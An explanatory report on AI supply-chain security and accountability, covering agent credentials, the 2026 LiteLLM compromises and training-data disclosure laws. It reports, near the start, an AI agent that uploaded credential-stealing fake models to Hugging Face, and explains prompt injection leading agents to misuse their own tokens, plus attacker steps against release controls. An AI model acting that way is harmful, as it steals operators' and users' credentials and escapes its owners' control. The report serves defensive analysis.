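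ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a smaller case, which the software security company JFrog reported in November 2026. An AI agent had uploaded fake models to Hugging Face that were designed to steal credentials from any server that loaded them. The models searched for the keys and passwords that a server holds for its programs, and for the token that identifies a program to its cluster. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no victims except the agent's operator, whose OpenAI key and database password leaked during a test.

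The case gives other companies a good reason to separate downloading from publishing. ThreatRoundup recommends that servers that load models from Hugging Face be unable to upload anything there. The appliance company's chatbot server doesn't need the write token that the pipeline uses for adapters, so the company should keep that token off the server.

### Credentials for AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a model decides what to do next and does it, for example by editing code or sending a message. The agent needs credentials for every system it works on. Its owner may not know in advance which systems those will be, so it is tempting to give the agent one token that grants access to everything. GitGuardian found such a token at Smithery, a service that hosts MCP connections. A flaw exposed the token, which would have let an attacker run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers and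 access the keys of thousands of customers.

Short-lived tokens help less with agents than with build pipelines. Agents read web pages, emails and documents, where attackers may hide instructions, a technique known as prompt injection. If an agent follows those instructions, it misuses its own valid token, so the attacker doesn't need to steal it. Companies have to rely on narrow permissions and human approval to limit the damage.

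In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It lists excessive privileges first among the risks. CyberScoop reports that the agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and short-lived credentials, and having a person approve high-impact actions. The system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions are high-impact. The security blogger jcmunera adds that the guidance calls for keeping a register of authorised agents, denying access to any agent not on it, and removing extra permissions as soon as a subtask ends.

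A detailed standard is still some way off. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026), a draft paper from NIST, proposed a project to test how existing identity standards could work for agents inside companies. The candidates include SPIFFE, for identifying agents, and OAuth, for controlling what they may do. OAuth is widely used to grant one program limited access to another. Much of the paper consists of questions, such as how to issue and revoke agents' keys, and how to give an agent minimal permissions when nobody can fully predict its actions.

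*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 responses. In November 2026, NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), summarized the comments and was still inviting more, but had no practice guide. NIST notes that many of the problems raised in the comments have troubled identity management for decades, so companies can start with existing methods.

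Suppose the appliance company runs an agent each week to look for new versions of its pinned models. The agent needs to read public repositories, run the chatbot's tests and propose a change to the manifest. It doesn't need to approve the change, upload an adapter or see customers' conversations. The company can give the agent its own account, with only the permissions it needs, so that the logs show which actions were the agent's and which were an engineer's. The account's token can expire when the weekly job ends. If a malicious model description then misleads the agent, the worst it can do to the chatbot is propose a bad change, which an engineer still has to approve.

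## The 2026 LiteLLM compromises as a test of the three practices

The developers of LiteLLM, a popular program for calling AI models, gave their own agent system far broader access than that. In October 2026 an attacker used this access to publish malware as an official LiteLLM release. Attackers had also published malicious versions in March by a different route. Between the two attacks, the developers adopted several of the practices described above, so comparing the attacks gives some idea of which practices stop which attacks.

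### A gateway that holds every provider's key

LiteLLM lets a program call more than 100 models through a single interface in OpenAI's format. Companies often run it as a gateway, a server that passes requests from their programs to the model providers and tracks spending. The appliance company might use one to switch its chatbot between hosted models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The gateway keeps each provider's key in its database, so the company's other programs don't need copies. This leaves fewer places for a key to leak, but storing the keys together makes the gateway a better target. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026), a Korean account of the October attack, points out that a break-in on one such server exposes the keys to every model account behind it.

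LiteLLM has more than 95 million downloads a month, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, and Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) reports that it is present in 36% of the cloud environments in the company's data. Shriki's *Off Guard* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 3,000 publicly accessible LiteLLM gateways. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no authentication.

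### March: uploads that went around the pipeline

The March attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran in their build pipeline. On March 19 a criminal group called TeamPCP published a poisoned version of Trivy, as BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* describes. The group also altered 75 of the 76 version tags for the add-on that runs Trivy on GitHub.

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three weaknesses that let this compromise spread to LiteLLM. The pipeline did not pin Trivy, all of its steps shared one environment, and that environment held permanent credentials for publishing to PyPI and the container registries. Trivy, a scanner that only needed to read code, could therefore also read the publishing credentials.

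On March 24 the attackers uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, bypassing the pipeline. The source code on GitHub stayed clean. PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes. CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool* reports 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. It also counts 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM, 88% of which would have accepted the malicious versions. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), users of the official container image were not affected because that image pins its dependencies.

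In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) gave a larger estimate, extending the possible exposure to hundreds of thousands of build pipelines. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that stolen data had appeared online. Ofonagoro's headline states that credentials were exposed, but the summary beneath it says only that the releases "may have exposed" them. The figure of 2,500 is better read as the number of organisations that had reason to replace their credentials than as a count of break-ins.

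LiteLLM's developers then rebuilt their pipeline. Park lists a separate repository for releases, trusted publishing on PyPI, signatures on container images, and version tags on Docker Hub (a public registry for container images) that nobody can move to a different image. In an attack like the one in March, a poisoned scanner would no longer find a permanent PyPI token, and an image uploaded outside the pipeline would lack the expected signature.

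### October: a release through the pipeline

The company's own account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), starts on May 27, when somebody committed a configuration file to one of LiteLLM's public repositories. The file contained the master key to an experimental system in which AI agents write code and propose changes on GitHub. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the commit and noted that the exposed keys needed to be revoked, but they never revoked the master key.

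The agent system needed a GitHub token to propose changes. Staff had given it a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, with full powers over every repository. On October 10, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used the master key to enter the system and took this token. The attacker then ran jobs in LiteLLM's internal repositories to collect the credentials the build system could read, including two engineers' GitHub tokens.

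The attacker used these tokens to try to make the release repository fetch its code from a repository the attacker controlled. The change needed an approval that the attacker couldn't get, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions, then pushed the change.

Normally, an authorised engineer had to start each release, and a special account locked to a physical device in the office had to approve it. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule earlier that week to get bug fixes out faster, so any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

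| Time on October 21 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:39 | Malicious version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Malicious container images appear |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the release |
| 13:23 | PyPI exposure ends |
| 13:51 | Exposure ends on GitHub's container registry |
| 14:20 | Exposure ends on Docker Hub |

The malware collected many kinds of credentials, including the provider keys in a gateway's database. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) traces the theft to code that runs when Python starts, so a machine could lose its credentials even if nobody used LiteLLM on it. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon cloud credentials could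 access. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by October 26.

Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000. The number of victims could be lower, because automated build systems and mirrors that copy the whole registry also download packages, or higher, because the count covers PyPI but not the container images, and one cached copy can reach many machines.

If LiteLLM still had 95 million downloads a month, it would normally be downloaded about 226,000 times in a 103-minute window. By this rough estimate, nearly four fifths of LiteLLM downloads from PyPI that morning were of older, harmless versions, presumably in large part because users had pinned them.

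### Which controls would have stopped the October attack

| Control | State on October 21 | Would it have stopped the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking the leaked key | Planned in May, never done | Yes, if done before October 10 |
| A narrow token for the agent system | Missing | It would have denied the attacker an owner's powers |
| Review of changes to the release repository | Working, then switched off | Only if the owner could not switch it off |
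| Approval tied to a physical device | Relaxed that week | Perhaps not |
| Trusted publishing and signed images | Working | No |
| Pinning an earlier version | Up to each user | Yes, for that user |
| A day's delay before installing | Up to each user | Yes, for that user |

Revocation was by far the easiest of these. It would have taken minutes and required no new technology, and the staff already knew they had to do it. Overwriting the commit achieved little. Wang's account links to the configuration file in a specific commit, which suggests that the overwritten version was still on GitHub five months later.

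A narrow token would have limited the damage even with the master key in an outsider's possession. The agents only had to propose changes, which does not require permission to change every repository's rules. But a narrow token would not have been enough on its own, because the attacker obtained the engineers' tokens by running jobs on new branches, and an agent that proposes code usually has to create branches. LiteLLM would also have had to keep valuable credentials away from jobs on unreviewed branches.

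The release record showed two approvers, but the attacker had taken both engineers' tokens through the same build system. Requiring two approvers protects against one careless or dishonest engineer, but much less against someone who can collect tokens in bulk, because a token is no evidence that its owner is present.

The device in the office was meant to supply that evidence. Wang doesn't blame the attack on the decision to relax the rule, because the owner's token could have relaxed or removed the rule too. Wang believes the attacker probably preferred the engineers' tokens because changing more settings would have left conspicuous entries in the audit log. The device might therefore have forced the attacker to leave more of these entries, with no guarantee that anybody would have noticed them in time. Two-factor login didn't help either, since GitHub treats this kind of token as having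 already passed it and doesn't require it again before sensitive changes.

On the day of the attack, LiteLLM wrote that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls". The controls were separate but not independent, because one token could switch off both the review and the approval rule. An independent control would have to be one that whoever owns the GitHub organisation could not switch off. For example, the company could keep a signing key on the office device and have users reject any release not signed with it.

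### Pins and delays on the user's side

Users could protect themselves by pinning a version, without knowing anything about LiteLLM's internal security. Anyone who had pinned version 1.106.2 kept getting that version. The people at risk on PyPI were those who installed the package without naming a version. Anyone who ran the container image tags "latest", "main-latest" or "main-stable" during the exposure was also at risk. The pipeline could move even the "main-stable" tag to a new image, and *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that all three tags pointed to infected images.

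A version number was enough in this case because the malware was released under a new one. In the Trivy attack, only a commit hash would have been reliable because the attackers changed nearly all of the add-on's version tags.

Pinning does not protect a user who updates the pin while a malicious version is available, such as at noon on October 21. A rule against installing releases less than a day old would have avoided both compromises, because the malicious versions stayed on PyPI for about 40 minutes in March and 103 minutes in October.

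Delaying the installation of new releases can help even if every user does it, because security companies examine new packages without depending on them. Park credits the first report of the October release to one such company, Upwind. Delays still rely partly on other users installing releases first, so if everyone waited a day, malware might take a day longer to surface.

A better objection is that waiting to install new releases delays security fixes. LiteLLM was due to disclose a vulnerability on October 27, and a user who waits a day after such an announcement gives attackers a day to exploit the flaw. LiteLLM has since opened a private registry where it distributes fixes for the most severe flaws before publishing them. For users without access to that registry, a delay of a day or two with a documented exception for urgent fixes seems a good compromise. The exception should require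 a named person to look at the release first, because an attacker can describe a malicious version as an urgent fix.

### A genuine signature on a malicious release

LiteLLM wrote that in the October compromise, "our own release pipeline built, signed and published" the malware. A user who checked the container image's signature would have correctly concluded that the image came from LiteLLM's official pipeline, but the signature could not show that an attacker had chosen the code the pipeline built. As in the TanStack attack, trusted publishing did not stop the attacker either.

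Provenance is still useful despite this limit. In March the compromised packages did not come from the pipeline, so a user who required proof of an official build would have had grounds to reject them. After LiteLLM blocked releases from outside the pipeline, the next attacker needed control of the pipeline itself and got it with a single token.

A more detailed build record might have helped in October. The pipeline had fetched its code from the attacker's repository, so the official source code for version 1.107.0 on GitHub contained no malware. If the record had listed where the code came from, and users had compared that entry with the repository they expected, they could have rejected the release, but both conditions are hard to meet. The signature check in LiteLLM's December release notes, reproduced in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026), names the release workflow and its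 main branch, so an attacker who again controlled that branch could produce an image that passes the check.

Comparing the published package with the public source would have exposed the malware in both attacks. After March, LiteLLM's developers did this for their earlier releases, checking them against the matching Git commits. A registry or an outside group could automatically run the same check on every new release of a popular package. An attacker with an owner's token could evade this check by adding malware to the official source, but reviewers would have a better chance of finding the malware there because the source is public.

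### Detection, scope and recovery

Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before*, found that jobs designed to steal credentials had run in LiteLLM's GitHub repository 11 days before the release. The company had records of these jobs, but apparently nobody was watching for them. An alert on unfamiliar jobs could have given it more than a week to revoke the tokens.

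Records were more useful for working out the scope. LiteLLM could name the one affected version, the exact images and the period of exposure. Two days after the attack, it had also reconstructed how the attacker got in, though this first explanation was partly wrong. According to Park, the company then believed that the owner's token had come from the logs of an exposed LiteLLM server.

The search was easy for users who had recorded exact versions. The appliance company could look for 1.107.0 in the manifests of its chatbot releases and have an answer in minutes. A company that ran "latest" would have to find out which image "latest" referred to at the time. Even good manifests might not cover engineers' laptops and build machines, where the malware worked just as well.

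A rollback alone was not enough to recover. Version 1.106.2 was known to be good, but affected users had to delete the malicious files before reinstalling it, because Python's package installer is a Python program and would have started the malware again. They then had to replace every credential their machines could reach.

LiteLLM had the same problem on a larger scale. It removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it could trust, and began revoking all tokens for every internal system and supplier. Removing the Docker Hub images took almost an hour longer than freezing the PyPI package because it was early morning in California and the company had to wake the people with access. A project with this many users should always have someone awake who can withdraw a release.

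The company replaced its image-signing key on October 23. Users also have to stop trusting the old key, since a saved copy of the malicious image would still pass a check against it. Since November 15, LiteLLM has signed releases without a stored key, but these signatures are tied to the pipeline's identity on GitHub, which the attacker controlled in October.

### How often this happens

Two compromises of one project in seven months are poor evidence of how common such attacks are. LiteLLM is an unusually attractive target because of the keys it holds. It has also published an unusually frank account of its mistakes, which makes it easier to study. That account comes from an interested party, and estimates of the damage come largely from security companies and the press.

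GitGuardian's retests showed that many leaked keys still work, but nobody knows what share of them leads to a malicious release. Nobody has counted the attacks that ordinary controls stop either, because blocked attempts are seldom publicized. The review rule on LiteLLM's release repository blocked the attacker's first attempt, and outsiders know about that attempt only because the second one succeeded.

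## From records to accountability

LiteLLM's records named one engineer as having started the malicious October release and another as having approved it. Neither had done so, because the attacker was using their tokens. The company eventually worked out most of what had happened, but that doesn't settle who should compensate users whose keys the malware stole. Records of this kind bear on four different questions:

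- Traceability: what happened? For the chatbot, this means which release gave an answer and what went into that release.
- Attribution: who did it?
- Accountability: who has to explain it and put it right?
- Liability: who pays?

Often one party causes a harm, another has to answer for it, and a third pays for it. If an engineer's edit to a prompt harms a customer, for example, the head of customer support may have to answer for the harm, and the employer or its insurer pays.

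A court can sometimes decide who must pay for an error without tracing its source. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what the chatbot told people, and it did not need to know which model or whose edit had produced the answer. Technical records matter more when a company wants to prevent a similar error or recover the cost from a supplier.

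### Five premises between a version record and a responsible person

According to CSIRO, co-versioning at several levels "enables tracking of accountable roles and liability". CSIRO's description of the co-versioning registry goes further and lists traceability and accountability as a single benefit. But a record of which parts belong together is mainly a tool for traceability. It leads to a responsible person only if five things are true:

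1. The record is complete.
2. The party it concerns cannot rewrite it.
3. It names a person, not a shared account.
4. Someone entitled to ask can read it.
5. A duty attaches to what it shows.

The first premise is often false, as the undeclared dependencies in public DVC pipelines showed. Gaps in training records are also permanent. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a developer can in principle regenerate an ordinary program's build log by rebuilding the program, but cannot regenerate the record of a training run this way.

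The second premise needs more than the precautions described so far. The appliance company can keep its manifests away from the people and programs that upload models, but it still owns the repository and can rewrite the history. After an accident, it also has the most to lose from an accurate record. An inexpensive remedy is to send each manifest's hash to an outside timestamping service on the day of release, so that any later edit can be detected. This doesn't help if the manifest was false when it was released.

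The name recorded on a change may not identify who is responsible for it. Git's author field holds whatever text the user typed into the settings, so it is unverified unless a signature or login backs it up. A login can be stolen, as LiteLLM's engineers found, or can belong to an AI agent, which can't be held accountable. Even a correct name usually identifies the person who made the change rather than the person who decided on it. For example, an engineer may have shortened the chatbot's answers at a manager's request.

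The last two premises are outside the versioning system. An injured customer can't inspect the company's repository without a law, a contract or a court order that grants access. If a manifest shows that a supplier changed a model without notice, the supplier can be held accountable for that only if it had a duty to give notice.

CSIRO's claim therefore holds only if it means that co-versioning provides evidence about responsibility, not that the record alone establishes liability. The company could make its records more useful for establishing liability by adding fields to its manifest for the named owner of each artifact and the person who approved the release. It should fill them in before an incident, when nobody yet has a reason to avoid being named.

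### A scalded customer and three recent changes

Suppose a customer asks the chatbot whether it is safe to open a pressure cooker while the pressure pin is still up. The manual says no, but the chatbot says yes, and steam scalds the customer. In the two weeks before the accident, the company had made three changes:

- It moved to a new version of the base model and retrained the adapter to match.
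- It added support conversations from an outside call centre to the fine-tuning data and retrained the adapter again.
- It edited the system prompt, the standing instructions in the prompt template, to ask for short and confident answers.

The investigation starts with the log of the conversation. If the company tagged every answer with the manifest's hash and the settings that control how the model picks its words, engineers can identify the release and reassemble it from saved files. Mainstream serving software doesn't add these tags yet, according to Cesarano and Monperrus, so the company would have had to add them itself.

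They can then put the customer's question to different combinations of old and new parts. A model's answers vary, so they ask it 200 times for each combination. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Base model | Fine-tuning data | System prompt | Dangerous answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | 0 |
| New | Old | Old | 1 |
| New | New | Old | 3 |
| New | Old | New | 2 |
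| New | New | New | 61 |

Undoing either the data change or the prompt change removes nearly all of the danger, so neither would have done much harm without the other. The base model's role is less clear. To test it, the engineers need an adapter trained on the new data for the old base model, which the company never made. They could train one now, but training runs vary, so a single new adapter would be weak evidence.

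An engineer continues the search in the data record and finds 30 new conversations about an older cooker whose pin stays up after the pressure has gone. The call centre's advice was correct for that cooker, but a cleaning script had removed the product names.

The company now knows a good deal about the cause. Each record still leaves a question that no engineer can answer:

| Record | What it settles | What it leaves to law or judgement |
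|---|---|---|
| Tagged conversation log | What the chatbot said, and which release said it | Whether the customer should have checked the manual |
| Saved files and repeated tests | Which changes led to the answer | How to divide blame between two changes that were nearly harmless alone |
| Provenance of each conversation | Where the misleading advice came from | Whether the call centre should have warned about the older cooker |
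| Test and approval records | What the company tested, and who approved the release | Whether a careful company would have tested this question |
| Contract with the call centre | What the call centre promised | Whether the promise covered use as training data |

The customer may not need most of these answers, because the company put the chatbot on its website and is the obvious party to sue. The answers matter more in a dispute between the company and the call centre, and they may also protect the engineer who edited the prompt. If that engineer tested the edit before the new conversations arrived, the test would have shown almost nothing wrong.

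If the company had used a hosted base model, the provider might have changed or retired it before the investigation began. The engineers then couldn't have run any of these tests, and they might never have found the cause.

### Who must keep records, and who may see them

Several laws now supply the missing premises, at least for some companies. They differ in who gets to read the record:

| Rule | Who must record what | Who may see it | Applies from |
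|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers: technical documentation and automatic logs. Deployers: the logs they control | Authorities, on request | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers: technical documentation | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request. Companies building on the model get a shorter version | August 2, 2025 |
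| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers: a summary of the training data | Everyone | August 2, 2025, or August 2, 2027 for older models |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI: a summary of the training data | Everyone | January 1, 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices: a software bill of materials | Authorities, on request | December 11, 2027 |

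Most obligations for high-risk AI systems, which include systems used in hiring and some medical devices, were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator, they now apply from December 2027 for the uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until the obligations apply, nobody can be fined for failing to keep the logs the Act requires.

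Even after 2027, the logging rule would not cover a chatbot that answers questions about kettles, because that is not a high-risk use. For the systems the rule does cover, the retention period for logs is too short. Companies must keep technical documentation for ten years but logs for only six months, unless another law requires longer. A company could therefore legally delete a log that would settle a case like the pressure cooker's before the customer has consulted a lawyer.

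The amendments did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. The power to fine providers of these models took effect on August 2, 2026, so there has been little time for cases. The adapter is unlikely to make the appliance company a provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

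California's law is broader. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists 12 topics that a summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, and whether the data contain copyrighted or personal information. The law applies to systems released since January 2022, with no exemption for small companies or free models. It also treats anyone who substantially modifies a system as a developer, and gives fine-tuning as an example. If Californians can use the chatbot, the appliance company may therefore have to publish a summary of its support conversations.

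In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the final version of California's AB 2013 as covering only the original developers, which doesn't fit the law's definition of a developer. Their account of enforcement is better supported. AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to use its general law against unfair competition, with fines of up to $2,500 per violation. The EU's fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. California's justice department has asked for money to monitor and enforce the law, but in the main court case so far, a developer sued the state.

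The Cyber Resilience Act, which the Digital Omnibus on AI did not amend, applies to the appliance company if its ovens connect to the internet. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The duty to keep a bill of materials starts in December 2027, so manufacturers cannot yet be penalized for missing lists. They will not have to publish the list, and it only has to cover top-level dependencies, so a compliant list could omit a deeply buried component like the one behind Log4Shell.

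Official guidance asks for more but binds nobody:

- In 2024 NIST advised developers to track the provenance of a model, its components and its derivatives.
- In May 2025 two US agencies, the NSA and CISA, published advice on AI data security with the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They recommend hashes and signatures for datasets, and a signed record of changes to which users can only add.
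- Also in 2025, a G7 working group on cyber security set out a shared vision for AI bills of materials.

Companies that keep records under such guidance decide for themselves who sees them. A customer can make the guidance binding by writing it into a contract, and a court might consult it when deciding what a careful company would have done.

Changes to EU liability law also give companies a reason to keep records. New product liability rules, which apply to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, treat software as a product. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to do so. The rules may not cover a chatbot's wrong answer, because they do not treat information itself as a product.

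### What developers have published

In January 2026, five months after the EU began requiring public summaries of the data used to train general-purpose AI models, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for these summaries and found four (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They came from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the company Bria AI. A fifth document, from Microsoft, resembled the official template but did not mention the law. The researchers found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

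A missing summary is not always a violation, since models released before August 2025 have until 2027 to publish one. But many large developers had released updated models after that date. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out the requirements. The search took place before fines were possible, so compliance may have improved since.

Blankvoort and colleagues scored the five documents on 242 criteria. The Swiss summary did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, and Microsoft's did worst, with 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had trained on public data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The scores reflect how fully and clearly each developer filled in the template, not whether the answers are true, which the researchers could not have checked without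 the training data.

California's law brought quicker results from some of the same companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had posted summaries by about the time of that search, according to Shen and colleagues. California's deadline had just arrived, while the EU's fines were seven months away, and California also requires less. Before passing the bill, legislators weakened its requirement from "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary", which the law does not define, according to Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025).

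Developers' summaries of their training data are correspondingly vague. OpenAI lists public data, data from partners, data from users and trainers, and synthetic data. Google covers all of its generative AI, from search to YouTube, in one brief statement. Anthropic gives the most detail, but Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the summaries is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright. An illustrator who wants to know whether a model was trained on a particular drawing might learn where a dataset came from and when the developer collected it, but not whether the drawing was in it.

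Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a summary of a model's training data is accurate. Shen and colleagues compare the problem to food labels in the United States, where the food regulator's random tests in 1994 found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. A laboratory can measure the vitamins in food, but no comparable test exists for training data, so false summaries could be at least as common and would be harder to catch.

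### The dispute over disclosure

The AI developer xAI sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company argued that training datasets are valuable because they are secret, and called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". It also argued that the law violates its right to free speech. xAI has since added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replied that it wants only high-level descriptions, and that xAI has not identified any trade secret it would have to publish.

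In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law, finding xAI's trade-secret claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. Popular AI reports that an appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had not ruled ten days later. The law remains in force, and xAI has posted its own summary. It is about as general as OpenAI's, so it is hard to see what a rival could learn from it. A more detailed record could reveal real secrets, such as how much of each source a developer used and how it filtered the data.

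Developers have other reasons for secrecy. Cesarano and Monperrus mention licences that forbid developers to disclose data they bought. Privacy can be another reason, because confirming that a hospital's dataset included someone's record could reveal that they were a patient there. A detailed record can also help attackers. A list of the websites in a regularly updated dataset would show them which lapsed domains to buy, and a bill of materials would show which components are out of date.

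Legal exposure probably explains more of the secrecy than any of these. Shen and colleagues argue that a developer may rationally choose to break a disclosure law rather than give evidence to people who might sue over copyright or privacy. Their argument is plausible because AB 2013's fines are tiny compared with Anthropic's settlement over pirated books. Publishers and authors have filed three copyright suits over xAI's model Grok, according to Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*. But fear of lawsuits is a poor reason for the law to permit secrecy, since one purpose of the EU's summaries is to help people enforce their rights. A legal fellow quoted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that companies shouldn't decide what the public gets to know about their systems.

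Much of the dispute eases if records can be disclosed without being published. One option is to show detailed records only to regulators, as the EU already requires for technical documentation. This protects trade secrets and keeps the details from attackers, but it only works if the regulator has staff who understand the records. Shen and colleagues doubt that US agencies do. Courts can also order a private inspection, and a US court has already let copyright owners inspect OpenAI's training data.

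Another option is to let people ask whether a particular work was in the training data. Shen and colleagues consider this the minimum that a copyright owner needs, but no current policy requires it. The answers would not be entirely clear-cut, because a search for exact matches misses paraphrases and translations, and models can reproduce a text word for word even when the training data contained no exact copy.

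A third option is the kind of signed statement about a single property that Cesarano and Monperrus suggest for a model's ancestry. For the chatbot's base model, this could work as follows:

1. Before training, the developer makes a full list of its data sources, adds a long random number so that nobody can guess the contents, and publishes the hash.
2. The appliance company asks whether the model was trained on a certain dataset with illegal images.
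3. The developer signs a statement that it was not.
4. If a dispute arises later, a court or auditor reads the full list in private, checks it against the published hash and compares it with the statement.

The developer can't change the list afterwards without detection, and customers never see the rest of it. But the developer could still have left a source off at the start. Proving that training used only the listed data would take one of the slower methods described earlier, such as replaying the run. Still, a false signed statement is much easier for a customer to act on than no statement, because it contains a specific promise to enforce.

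The appliance company doesn't have to wait for legislators to require any of this. Its contract with the call centre could require a signed statement of which products each batch of conversations concerns. The contract could also give an agreed auditor access to the call centre's records after an accident, and specify who pays if the statement was wrong. The company has less bargaining power with a large model developer, and none with the hobbyist who uploaded the quantized copy for free.
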